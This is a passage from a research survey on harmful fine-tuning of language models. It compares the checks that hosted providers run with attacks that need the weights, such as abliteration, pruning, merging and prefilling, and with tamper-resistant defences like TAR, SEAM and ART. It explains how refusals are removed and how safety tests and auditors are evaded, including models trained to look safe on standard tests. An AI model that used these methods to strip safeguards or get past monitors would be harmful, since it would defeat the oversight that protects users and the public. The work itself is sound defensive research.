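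This defence requires the provider to run the whole loop. Huang and colleagues assume that the customer controls only the prompts and the scores, and they had to build their own test system because Tinker did not let them change the sampling and update steps. A Tinker customer can also write the loss, so reversing the customer's scores would not be a reliable defence there. It would better suit a managed service like Bedrock's, where the provider receives the scores and computes the update.

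### What OpenAI's own attack on gpt-oss achieved

All these attacks mainly stopped models from refusing requests they could already fulfil. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how much further a well-resourced attacker could go. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a near-final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

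They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. To represent the strongest attack of this kind, they used the reinforcement learning system with which OpenAI trains its own reasoning models. The work had two parts:

- **Removing refusals.** They rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with some adjustment of the settings the model kept its score on a difficult science test.
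- **Raising ability.** They trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking competition challenges with a terminal and a browser.

They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed-weight o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 without its usual refusals.

| Area | Change from the original gpt-oss | Compared with other open-weight models | Compared with o3 |
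| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | Large gains on several tests | Generally the strongest, often by a small margin | Slightly better on one internal test and worse on the rest; similar on outside tests |
| Cybersecurity | Slight gain, within the margin of error | Not compared | No better on any test |

Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On one test of long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the altered model scored above the human expert baseline. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, despite extra training on that skill.

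In cybersecurity, the original model never refused the test tasks, so removing refusals could not help. The browser also added little. The trained model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early. Supervised training and several ways of choosing among multiple attempts added at most four percentage points.

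OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability in either area. In biology, OpenAI defines "High" as the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

OpenAI was testing its own product before release, so it had an interest in a reassuring result. Wallace and colleagues do give several reasons they may have underestimated the risk. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were basic, and they did not try further training on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. They also didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with those models and exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

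The modest gain from extra training also reflects OpenAI's earlier, extensive reinforcement learning on gpt-oss, which left less to gain than there might be in a model with little such training. The comparison is also dated, because OpenAI plans to retire o3 on December 11, 2026. An attacker using a stronger open-weight model today would start from a higher level of ability, and Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually cross the "High" threshold.

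The study used full access to the model, but the attack it describes depended mainly on control of the training loop, including the tasks, tools and scoring, and on a large amount of computation. A low-level training API such as Tinker also gives customers control of the loop, though Tinker would restrict them to LoRA adapters. Thinking Machines' finding that LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning suggests that this restriction might not hinder an attacker much. OpenAI's RFT service offered much less control, because customers could choose only from fixed grader types and could not write the training loop.

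## Checks a provider runs before, during and after training

A provider that trains a customer's model on its own machines can check who the customer is, read the training data, change how the training works, test the finished model, filter its answers and shut it down. An attacker with a copy of the weights faces none of these checks, while one using the hosted API has to get past every check the provider runs, though all of them have gaps.

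### Who may submit a job

The provider first decides which accounts can train models. OpenAI, for instance, no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers. At this point the provider can see who is asking and what they have done before, but not what they plan to do. A restriction like OpenAI's stops an attacker who would have to open a new account, but not an established customer who turns malicious or someone who has taken over an established customer's account.

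### Screening the training data

OpenAI screens files when a job starts, including the test data in reinforcement fine-tuning. Once a file passes, customers can reuse it without waiting again. The rejection message, which a customer quoted in *Fine-tuning blocked* on OpenAI's developer forum, gives two possible reasons: the file contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies, or it attempts to create outputs that violate them.

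Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, describes a similar check for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If Microsoft finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer pays nothing. Customers can't change the thresholds.

Less is publicly known about the checks at Google and Amazon. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reports that mitigations are in place for Google's tuning service and for Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock, but doesn't describe them. It is therefore unclear from the report whether either company checks the data, the finished model or only the model's answers.

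The providers don't publish their exact rules, but OpenAI's message suggests something like this:

reject the file if (number of examples with s(xᵢ) > t) ÷ n > q

Here, s(xᵢ) is a harm score for example i, t is the score at which an example counts as harmful, n is the number of examples, and q is the share of harmful examples the provider will tolerate.

A rule of this form checks each example separately and counts the results. Any harm comes from the weights that all the examples produce together, and may appear only in the trained model's behaviour. The 100 damaging but harmless-looking examples that Guan and colleagues picked from Dolly would presumably pass any reasonable content filter. Changing t or q doesn't solve this, because no individual example is the problem.

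Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran the datasets from eight known attacks through OpenAI's moderation filter. The filter flagged nothing in most of them. The two datasets with the most flags both drew on HelpSteer, an ordinary public dataset in which the filter flags 10.75% of examples. One flagged passage discussed why people fear death. In one of these two datasets, the filter flagged none of the examples the attack depended on.

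A stricter filter would therefore block more honest customers without necessarily stopping these attacks. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes one such customer, an organisation training a classifier that needed violent examples. Microsoft's check counted 70 violations for violence and failed the job, even though the organisation already had approval to modify the filters on its finished models.

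Li and colleagues report that researchers have got harmful training past such screening. In one case, it also got past later checks. The usual reply is that later checks can still catch what the screening misses, because they cover the training itself or the model it produces.

### Changing the training itself

While a job runs, the provider controls every update, so it can mix in safety examples, drop suspicious ones, or steer the model's internal activity away from undesirable concepts. *Surgery* assumes that the provider can't separate harmful examples from harmless ones, so any defence has to work on the mixed data.

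These defences don't require the provider to identify an attacker, but a provider that relies on them alone may never learn that someone attempted an attack.

The provider also decides when training stops, so it can end a job within the range where it has tested its defence. An attacker who holds the weights can keep training beyond that range. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences on open models by continuing harmful training for three epochs. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, although one defence kept harmfulness low on one model.

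Customers need training metrics from the provider to notice when a job is going wrong, but those metrics can also leak information useful to an attacker.

### OpenAI's test of the finished model

When a job finishes, OpenAI tests the model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists 13 categories, grouped here by subject:

| Subject | OpenAI's categories |
| --- | --- |
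| Hate and harassment | hate, hate/threatening, harassment/threatening |
| Self-harm | self-harm/intent, self-harm/instructions |
| Sexual content | sexual, sexual/minors |
| Violence | violence |
| Illegal acts and prohibited advice | illicit, advice |
| Private or restricted data | sensitive, highly-sensitive |
| Ideology | propaganda |

Each of the thirteen categories has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many of the evaluated examples in any one category fail. The guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of test examples. Some definitions are circular. For example, the guide defines "advice" as advice or guidance that violates OpenAI's policies. Hacking and weapons have no category of their own and presumably fall under "illicit" or "advice".

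OpenAI uses the same 13 categories for reinforcement fine-tuning. If a customer pauses a reinforcement job, OpenAI also screens the partly trained model before making it available, so the customer can't avoid the test by stopping early.

Microsoft tests the tuned model by simulating a conversation with it, as it does with its base models. The test covers the same four kinds of harm as the data check, and Microsoft blocks deployment if harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate. None of the four corresponds to OpenAI's "illicit" category. Microsoft stores only whether the model is deployable, and doesn't charge for a training run whose model fails.

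Tests of a fine-tuned model's behaviour can catch problems even when the training data looked harmless, but they can miss behaviour that the test prompts don't trigger. If a model gives harmful answers to a share p of prompts, and the provider draws k test prompts at random, the chance that none of them reveals the problem is (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 0.1% and 1,000 test prompts, that chance is about 37%. A provider that tolerates a few failures would pass such a model more often.

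An attacker can improve the odds of passing a safety test by training a model to behave well on standard questions and badly only on prompts the attacker knows to send. Egler and colleagues found that several of their eight attacked models looked fairly safe on a standard set of 330 harmful requests until they adapted the requests to the particular attack. All eight had been fine-tuned through OpenAI's service and had evaded its existing defences.

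The test can also fail honest customers' models. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses reported that a dataset that had passed earlier now produced a model that failed, with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again.

### What a rejection tells the customer

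When a model fails, OpenAI sends a message naming the categories that missed their thresholds. The customer can also retrieve the results programmatically, and OpenAI suggests using them to decide where more training data is needed. Microsoft also names the harm types a model failed on, and its data check gives sample line numbers for the offending examples.

An honest customer needs to know which categories its model failed so that it can find the cause. For example, a company whose customer-service model fails on "harassment/threatening" can look for abusive messages in its chat logs. But the same information shows an attacker which categories the model still fails and which it already passes. Microsoft also doesn't charge for rejected attempts.

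Hiding the categories would slow attackers, but they would still learn something from every acceptance or refusal, and honest customers would lose the information they need to fix their data. It seems better to keep showing the categories and have a person review accounts whose jobs fail repeatedly. Neither company mentions such a review on its page.

### Auditing the whole job

Egler and colleagues tested a more thorough check, in which an AI agent investigates a job before the provider deploys the model. They used Claude Sonnet 4, with access to the training data, the original model and the tuned one. An audit might go like this:

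1. The agent reads some of the training examples and forms a suspicion about what they teach.
2. It sends the same questions to both models and compares the answers.
3. It adapts a set of harmful requests to the suspected attack and runs them on the tuned model.
4. It gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

The provider then blocks any job that scores above a chosen threshold. With each set of tools, Egler and colleagues audited eight attacked models and five harmless ones 20 times each, for totals of 160 and 100 audits. The table shows the share of attack audits that raised an alarm, at three false-alarm rates.

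| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The full set of tools also included summaries of the entire dataset and the ability to run code. Examining both the data and the model's behaviour clearly helps, because an agent that has read the data can base its questions to the model on what it found, unlike a fixed test.

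The headline detection rate of 56.2% at a 1% false alarm rate is fragile, though, because that 1% is a single audit out of 100, and those 100 audits covered only five benign models. Raising the threshold to exclude that audit cuts detection to 6.2%. Running ten audits and giving their reports to a final auditor looked more reliable. When the auditors could only inspect the data and question both models, this method caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms.

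Even if the auditor's false-alarm rate is really 1%, it would cause problems for a large service. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 jobs are malicious. The auditor would catch five or six of them and also flag about 100 honest jobs, so most alarms would be wrong. A provider could use the alarms to choose jobs for human review, but could hardly use them to close accounts automatically. About 44% of malicious jobs would also get through on the first try.

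Some false alarms come from real changes in the model. After tuning on Kashmiri text, one model occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very coherently, and the auditor gave it high scores. Egler and colleagues also note that a strong enough auditor can get a harmless model to misbehave, so more capable auditors won't necessarily raise fewer false alarms.

Cost is less of an obstacle. An audit that only examined the data and questioned the models cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning jobs, though audits with more tools cost more. Claude Sonnet 4 is also well behind today's models, so repeating the audits with a current model might catch more.

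### Comparing the tuned weights with the originals

A provider has both sets of weights, so it can look for signs of harmful training without asking the model anything. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, propose a method called TRACE. The provider first trains reference models, some only to comply with harmful requests and others only on safe or ordinary tasks. It then approximates the change in a customer's weights as a mixture of the average changes in the two groups:

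ΔW ≈ aH + bN

H is the average harmful change, N is the average harmless change, and a and b are the non-negative amounts of H and N that fit best. The harm score is a ÷ (a + b).

Bao and colleagues tested TRACE on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful model above a random harmless one, was between 0.91 and 1.00, depending on the setting. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. TRACE also distinguished models trained to comply with harmful prompts from models trained to refuse the same prompts, so it was detecting what the models had learned to do, not just the subject of the data. Each base model needs its own references, but four to eight of each kind worked nearly as well as sixteen.

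AUROC doesn't give the detection rate at a false-alarm rate a provider could accept, and high scores don't always replicate. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compared the internal activity of tuned and original models and reported perfect separation when only 1% of the training examples were harmful. The alarm threshold implied false alarms on fewer than 2.5% of clean models. The main tests used a model with only half a billion parameters. When Bao and colleagues tried CANARY on larger models and different data, its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.73. No outside group has yet tested TRACE in a similar way.

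*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of finding hidden behaviour from the differences between two models. Every method failed in at least one case, and the paper does not claim to offer a complete detector.

### Filters and logs on the deployed model

Once the model is in use, the provider can see the actual requests and answers. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* describes filters on both that block a request and return an error naming the category. Customers can configure all of these filters. Google's *Safety overview* distinguishes filters that customers can't change from content filters whose thresholds they can set.

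According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, Google also uses automated classifiers to detect policy violations in its generative AI services. If they detect suspicious activity that needs investigation, Google may log the customer's prompts, but only to determine whether a violation occurred. Under that rule, a harmful request that the classifiers miss wouldn't trigger logging.

Ordinary filters can miss many harmful requests when they are disguised in a way the tuned model understands. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested monitors on tuned copies of the open-weight Llama-3.1-70B. OpenAI's moderation filter caught between 0% and 0.2% of the disguised harmful requests. A probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations and turns it into a probability of harm, caught between 97% and 100%. It classified ordinary tasks correctly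 at least 99.6% of the time. It also worked on kinds of disguise absent from its training data, though a probe trained only on undisguised requests did much worse. The researchers didn't test the probe against attackers who knew about it and tried to defeat it.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the changes in a model's weights to monitor the model in use. The method breaks the change in each of certain matrices into simple pieces and keeps the 20 largest. These pieces give directions in the model's activations, and the monitor learns the range of values that ordinary requests produce along each direction. It flags any request that falls outside these ranges. On models trained to drop their safeguards when a secret phrase appears, it caught 93% to 100% of the requests containing the phrase, with false alarms below 1%. It was less reliable for broader changes, detecting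 36% to 95% of questions about topics that models had been trained to forget.

A customer of a closed-weight service can't switch off monitors like these, because the provider runs the model. Both studies used open models, and neither shows that a commercial provider has adopted its method.

### Suspension and withdrawal

If a check finds a harmful model after deployment, the provider can stop serving it or close the account. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide explains how a model can fail before deployment but gives no procedure for suspending a customer. Speed matters because withdrawing the model doesn't remove answers the attacker has already saved. Someone who wants one set of instructions may need the model for only a few minutes. Withdrawal is more effective against an attacker who needs the model for weeks, for example to run a fraud operation.

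## Attacks that need the weights

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change a model through a training loop, which a provider can run for an attacker without revealing the model. Other attacks read or change parts of the model that fine-tuning services keep hidden. The table sorts these attacks by what the attacker must be able to do.

| The attacker must be able to | Attacks that depend on it | What a hosted fine-tuning API offers instead |
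| --- | --- | --- |
| Read activations and gradients | Locating the refusal direction, gradient-guided prompt search | Answers, and sometimes token probabilities |
| Write to the weights | Abliteration, pruning, merging | Changes through the provider's own training code |
| Choose any loss or optimiser | Training on activations, training tailored to a known defence | A short list of training methods |
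| Control each token of an answer | Writing the answer's opening, ruling out refusal phrases | Finished answers, with partial control on some services |
| Run the model without filters | All of the above | Filters, logs and a provider that can close the account |

### Abliteration

Abliteration removes the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, then taking it out of an activation h leaves

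h′ = h − (h·r)r

Suppose the model's activation is h = (3, 4) and the refusal direction is r = (0, 1). Then h·r is 4, and subtracting 4r from h gives h′ = (3, 0). The model loses the part of its activity that would have led to a refusal and keeps the rest. An attacker can make this subtraction permanent by building it into the weight matrices. The procedure needs only a few hundred prompts and enough hardware to run the model, with no training and no harmful answers.

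Hosted services, including Tinker, don't let customers record activations or edit weight matrices directly. However, Tinker's customers can download most of the base models it offers and do both on their own machines.

Abliteration can leave a model's performance almost unchanged. When Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) abliterated Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 68% to 67%. Larger models are harder to abliterate. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) describes the process as uncertain at frontier scale and often damaging to the model, though researchers have demonstrated it on Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters.

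Abliteration also works on at least one strong recent model. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai 64% to 100% of the time. These techniques included abliteration, according to Wright (2026) in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, also report that the attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The comparison partly reflects access, since outsiders don't have Claude's weights and so can't abliterate it.

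### Pruning and merging

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. Developers normally prune the weights that matter least, to make a model smaller. An attacker looks for weights that matter a lot for refusals and little for anything else, which requires measuring each weight's influence on both. The finding that deleting about 3% of the weights makes safety collapse suggests that such weights exist. But in the comparison by Russinovich and colleagues, the pruning method TwinBreak did worse overall than abliteration, so an attacker with the weights has little reason to prefer it.

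Merging combines models that share an architecture, often by averaging them:

w = λw₁ + (1 − λ)w₂

Hobbyists merge models by averaging their weights, which can combine skills such as mathematics and coding. If one parent model has lost its safeguards, the merged model may lose some of them too. An attacker could therefore take a published model whose safeguards someone else has removed and merge it with a newer specialised version, without doing any training. This is not possible through a hosted service that gives the customer only the name of a finished model, not its weights.

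There is less evidence on merging than on abliteration. Casper and colleagues list pruning, merging and quantisation (storing weights at lower precision) among the changes known to weaken safety, but note that researchers had not yet studied them as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models.

### Gradient-guided prompts and custom losses

Gradient-guided prompt search looks for text that makes the model comply, without changing the weights. The attacker adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and measures the loss on an agreeable reply. The attacker then computes the gradient for the added tokens to estimate how replacing each one would change the loss, tests the most promising swaps, keeps the best, and repeats.

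With 20 added tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 2 million possible single-token swaps. An attacker without gradients would have to try them one at a time, whereas gradients give a rough ranking of all of them in one pass through the model. Hosted services don't return these gradients, but an attacker can run the search on an open model and try the resulting text on a closed one, where it sometimes works.

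In a latent-space attack, the attacker searches for a list of numbers to add to the model's activations. These numbers need not correspond to any text. The attack requires write access to the model while it runs.

Someone with the weights can also train on a loss that depends on activations, or switch to an optimiser that works better against a particular defence. Job-based fine-tuning APIs allow neither, and even Tinker doesn't expose activations. These options matter most against safeguards that make ordinary training difficult, such as Rosati and colleagues' SpecDef.

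### Control over how an answer begins

Because a language model writes one token at a time, whoever runs it can intervene between tokens. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first few words of the answer and lets the model continue. Refusals usually come at the start, so an agreeable opening gets the model past the point where it would refuse.

Some hosted services give developers part of this control. Anthropic's API let developers write the opening of an earlier Claude model's answer, but the company dropped the option for newer models. OpenAI has let developers raise or lower the probability of chosen tokens on some of its models. Providers can still filter the finished answer, and can withdraw these features if people abuse them.

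Kuo and colleagues found that a simple prefill increased attack success much less than abliteration did. Prefilling one fixed opening raised the success rate on a set of harmful requests from 13% to 20% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 16% to 37% on a 3-billion-parameter one. Abliteration raised the rates to 85% and 59%. An attacker who tailored the opening to each request would probably do better than one who used a fixed opening.

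### Why tamper-resistant safeguards face a harder test

A defence on a hosted service only has to hold for the training that the provider allows. A tamper-resistant safeguard has to hold for anything that people might do to the released weights. If w is the released model and a(w) is the model after attack a, the developer needs

harm(a(w)) ≤ acceptable limit, for every attack a that someone can afford

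The developer has to choose the weights before releasing them and can't revise them afterwards. Attackers choose their method after the release, with access to the weights and often to a paper explaining the defence. They can fine-tune with any learning rate, any data and any number of steps. They need only one attempt to succeed, and nobody else sees the attempts that fail.

Attackers also don't need the altered model to perform well on every task. Kuo and colleagues point out that an attacker with both versions can send ordinary requests to the original and only the harmful ones to the altered model.

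Designers of these safeguards often report that they withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers test them, the best hold for only several hundred training steps. Part of the gap comes from the different units, because 10,000 examples in batches of 16 make only 625 steps. Safeguards that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

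A small change to the fine-tuning settings can also defeat a safeguard. When Rosati and colleagues retrained the TAR model, the lowest learning rate recovered almost nothing, but every higher rate they tried succeeded. A developer who had tested only the lowest rate would have concluded that the safeguard worked. Kuo and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which simple variations on a fine-tuning attack also broke such safeguards.

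As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing the effects of harmful fine-tuning before its release.

### Abliteration against TAR and SEAM

In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues tested whether two well-known tamper-resistant safeguards could withstand attacks that involve no training. TAR is short for tampering attack resistance. During TAR training, the developer's software repeatedly does the following:

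1. It copies the model and runs several steps of harmful fine-tuning on the copy.
2. It checks whether the copy still prefers refusals to harmful answers.
3. It adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will hold up better.

SEAM tries to make harmful training destroy the model's usefulness. Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g₂ the gradient on ordinary ones. A small training step against g₁, with step size α, changes the loss on ordinary answers by about

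−α g₁·g₂

SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in opposing directions, which makes g₁·g₂ negative and the change positive. Each step towards harmful answers then makes the model worse at ordinary ones.

Both methods are designed to resist gradient-based attacks, but neither trains the model against an attacker who edits out the refusal direction. The table shows the attack success rates, in per cent, that Kuo and colleagues reported for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An automated judge decided whether each answer was harmful.

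| Test requests | Added safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | None | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
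| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

SEAM offered almost no protection against abliteration. TAR looks much stronger, but there are two reasons to doubt it.

TAR damaged the model. It scored 47% on the general-knowledge test, compared with 68% for the original and 63% with SEAM. Without any attack, the TAR model also complied with harmful requests on HarmBench more often than the original did.

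The TAR figures also vary within the paper. A second table gives abliteration's success against TAR on HarmBench as 77%, compared with 33% in the first. In a later experiment on BeaverTails with the same base model, it was 83% rather than 26%. We can be fairly confident that abliteration beats SEAM, but we can't be confident about how well TAR resists it.

The success rates also depend on the attacker being persistent. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit on the 8B models and counted a request as a success if any version worked. Against SEAM, a single version picked at random succeeded on only 4% of BeaverTails requests. With 20 random versions, at least one succeeded on 39% of requests. If the attempts were independent, we would expect 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%, so some requests must be harder than others for every version.

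Choosing versions using a separate set of requests worked much better. The single best version reached 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. The best ten reached 70%, 96% and 93%, respectively. An attacker with a private copy can run this selection without a provider monitoring it.

#### Training against abliteration

Kuo and colleagues also propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), a defence that applies TAR's idea to abliteration. At each training step, ART abliterates the model at whichever layer makes harmful answers most likely, then adjusts the original weights so that the edited model becomes worse at producing those answers. The table shows attack success rates on BeaverTails for Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google.

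| Added safeguard | Abliteration: without ART → with ART | Abliteration and prefilling: without ART → with ART |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93% → 49% | 96% → 67% |
| SEAM | 80% → 64% | 76% → 68% |
| TAR | 76% → 55% | 66% → 56% |

ART helps, but about half the attacks still work even in the best result. Used alone, ART also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

Protection against abliteration does not carry over to fine-tuning, and an attacker would use whichever method worked better. On Llama-3.1-8B, ART alone cut abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning's at 77%. Combining TAR and ART lowered fine-tuning's success rate to 43%, the lowest of any combination tested, while abliteration's was 67%.

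### Models without the dangerous knowledge

TAR, SEAM and ART leave most of the model's harmful knowledge in place and are meant to block access to it. *Deep Ignorance* is the best evidence that filtering the training data instead can survive determined tampering. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

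The filter first searched every document for a list of specialist terms and flagged those with at least two. The stricter version discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed flagged documents from the final stage of training and kept the harmless ones. The keyword search and classifier together used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

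O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a test in which the model rates each answer separately.

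The main attack trained the filtered models on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards in the comparison. Harmless training on Wikipedia text didn't bring back the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful material.

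Several things still worked against the filtered models:

- **Supplying the information.** The models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but fine-tuning the model and then supplying the passage defeated every defence they tried.
- **Changing activations.** Latent-space attacks were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but not when the model rated answers separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks taught the models to guess better.
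- **Giving examples.** Showing a model 16 solved questions first was more effective against filtering than against circuit breaking. Combining the two defences made the models resistant to it.

The attack in which the attacker supplies a passage may be less serious than it sounds, because an attacker who has the right passage could read it without a model. But a model might still help someone find, combine and apply material they could not have used alone.

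Filtering also addresses a narrower problem than harmful fine-tuning usually poses, because it limits what a model knows but not whether it will comply. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can durably remove knowledge of a whole field of science, but not simple tendencies such as toxicity or refusal. It is unclear whether filtering could remove skills with both good and bad uses, such as finding software flaws. Results for large models are mixed, and OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss appeared ineffective in the company's own tests.

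The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs, so the computing is not much of an obstacle in itself. Casper and colleagues think that collecting the training data might be a bigger one, but nobody has established how big. Teaching the models false biology, which might have made the missing knowledge harder to restore, brought no clear improvement over filtering.

### Partly protected releases

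A developer could also publish most of a model's weights and protect a small part that matters for safety. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version in which users can train most of the model, but harmful examples have no effect on it.

They insert an extra layer after the model's last ordinary layer. For an activation h, written as a row of numbers, the layer's output is

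O(h) = (hWhᵀ)h

W is a fixed matrix and hWhᵀ is a single number, so the layer only rescales h. A second added module reverses the rescaling, so the model answers as before.

During training, however, every term in the layer's gradient contains hW or hWᵀ. The developer builds W from directions absent from the activations h of a set of harmful examples, so that hW is zero for those examples. No gradient then passes back to the earlier layers, and the model learns nothing from the examples.

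An exact zero would also erase the layer's output and leave nothing for the second module to restore. In practice, the method blocks the gradient whenever hW falls below a threshold. This also blocks the gradient for harmful examples that resemble the ones the developer used.

Across six combinations of model and dataset, attack success after harmful fine-tuning stayed close to its level before release. The trade-off between safety and usefulness was clearer on BeaverTails. Huang and colleagues present this as a test of the blocking mechanism and don't claim it is a finished product.

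The results depend on strong assumptions:

- The attacker can't delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part.
- The attacker uses only supervised fine-tuning, with about 100 harmful examples and a single GPU.
- The attacker's examples resemble the developer's.

Huang and colleagues justify the restriction on tampering by arguing that it would require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. This is doubtful for a small added module with a published design, unless the developer finds a secure way to lock it in place. The researchers mention encryption and entangling the module with the rest of the network, but leave open how well either would work. Even a perfectly locked module wouldn't stop abliteration, because the module only blocks gradients and abliteration doesn't use them.

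Keeping part of the model on the developer's server would make that part harder to tamper with. But Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a hidden part when it is small, and nobody knows how much a developer would have to hide to prevent this. The user's machine would also have to contact the server for every token. Tying a model to secure hardware requires specialised equipment. Methods for running an encrypted model currently work only for models with up to tens of millions of parameters. Under any of these schemes, users can't run the whole model on their own, so the release is no longer open-weight in the usual sense.

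### Copies that nobody can recall

A released model stays exposed to attacks discovered after its release. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, and in 2024 Arditi and colleagues described how to remove the refusal direction. Meta could defend later models, but it could not update the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded. A hosted provider that learns of a new attack can change its filters for every customer at once.

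Stripped versions are just as permanent. Hadley reports that they circulate on the same public repositories as the originals, sometimes within days of a release. In July 2026, his organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, tested 27 models on requests for help with terrorism. Two were stripped versions that anyone could download, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across the whole sample, the models fully refused 57% of requests. In this pilot, the testers made each request only once and did not try to get round refusals.

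Some open models are too large for most people to run. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 5.6 terabytes, far too much for a home computer to run. Hadley warned that this barrier would disappear as soon as someone offered a stripped frontier model as an online service.

At least one company already sells something close to this. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes access to a stripped version of GLM-5.3 through a browser or an API. Wright reports that the company added a cheaper model based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in October 2026. It markets both models to security researchers who need a model to imitate attackers.

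A customer of this service needs no technical skill, because the company has already removed the safeguards. According to WYSU (2026), removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise but became much more accessible in the months before May 2026.

Selling access online restores some of the control lost with open weights, because the company runs the model and can refuse requests. A company spokesperson said its models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Someone who wants a model without those limits can still download GLM-5.3 and remove its safeguards themselves.

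## Measured comparisons of hosted models and open weights

Most studies of harmful fine-tuning test either closed models through a provider's service or open models on the researchers' own machines. Only a few have run comparable attacks on both. Qi and colleagues did so in 2023 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2. The largest comparison since then is *Jailbreak-Tuning*, published in July 2025 by Murphy and colleagues, mostly at the research non-profit FAR.AI.

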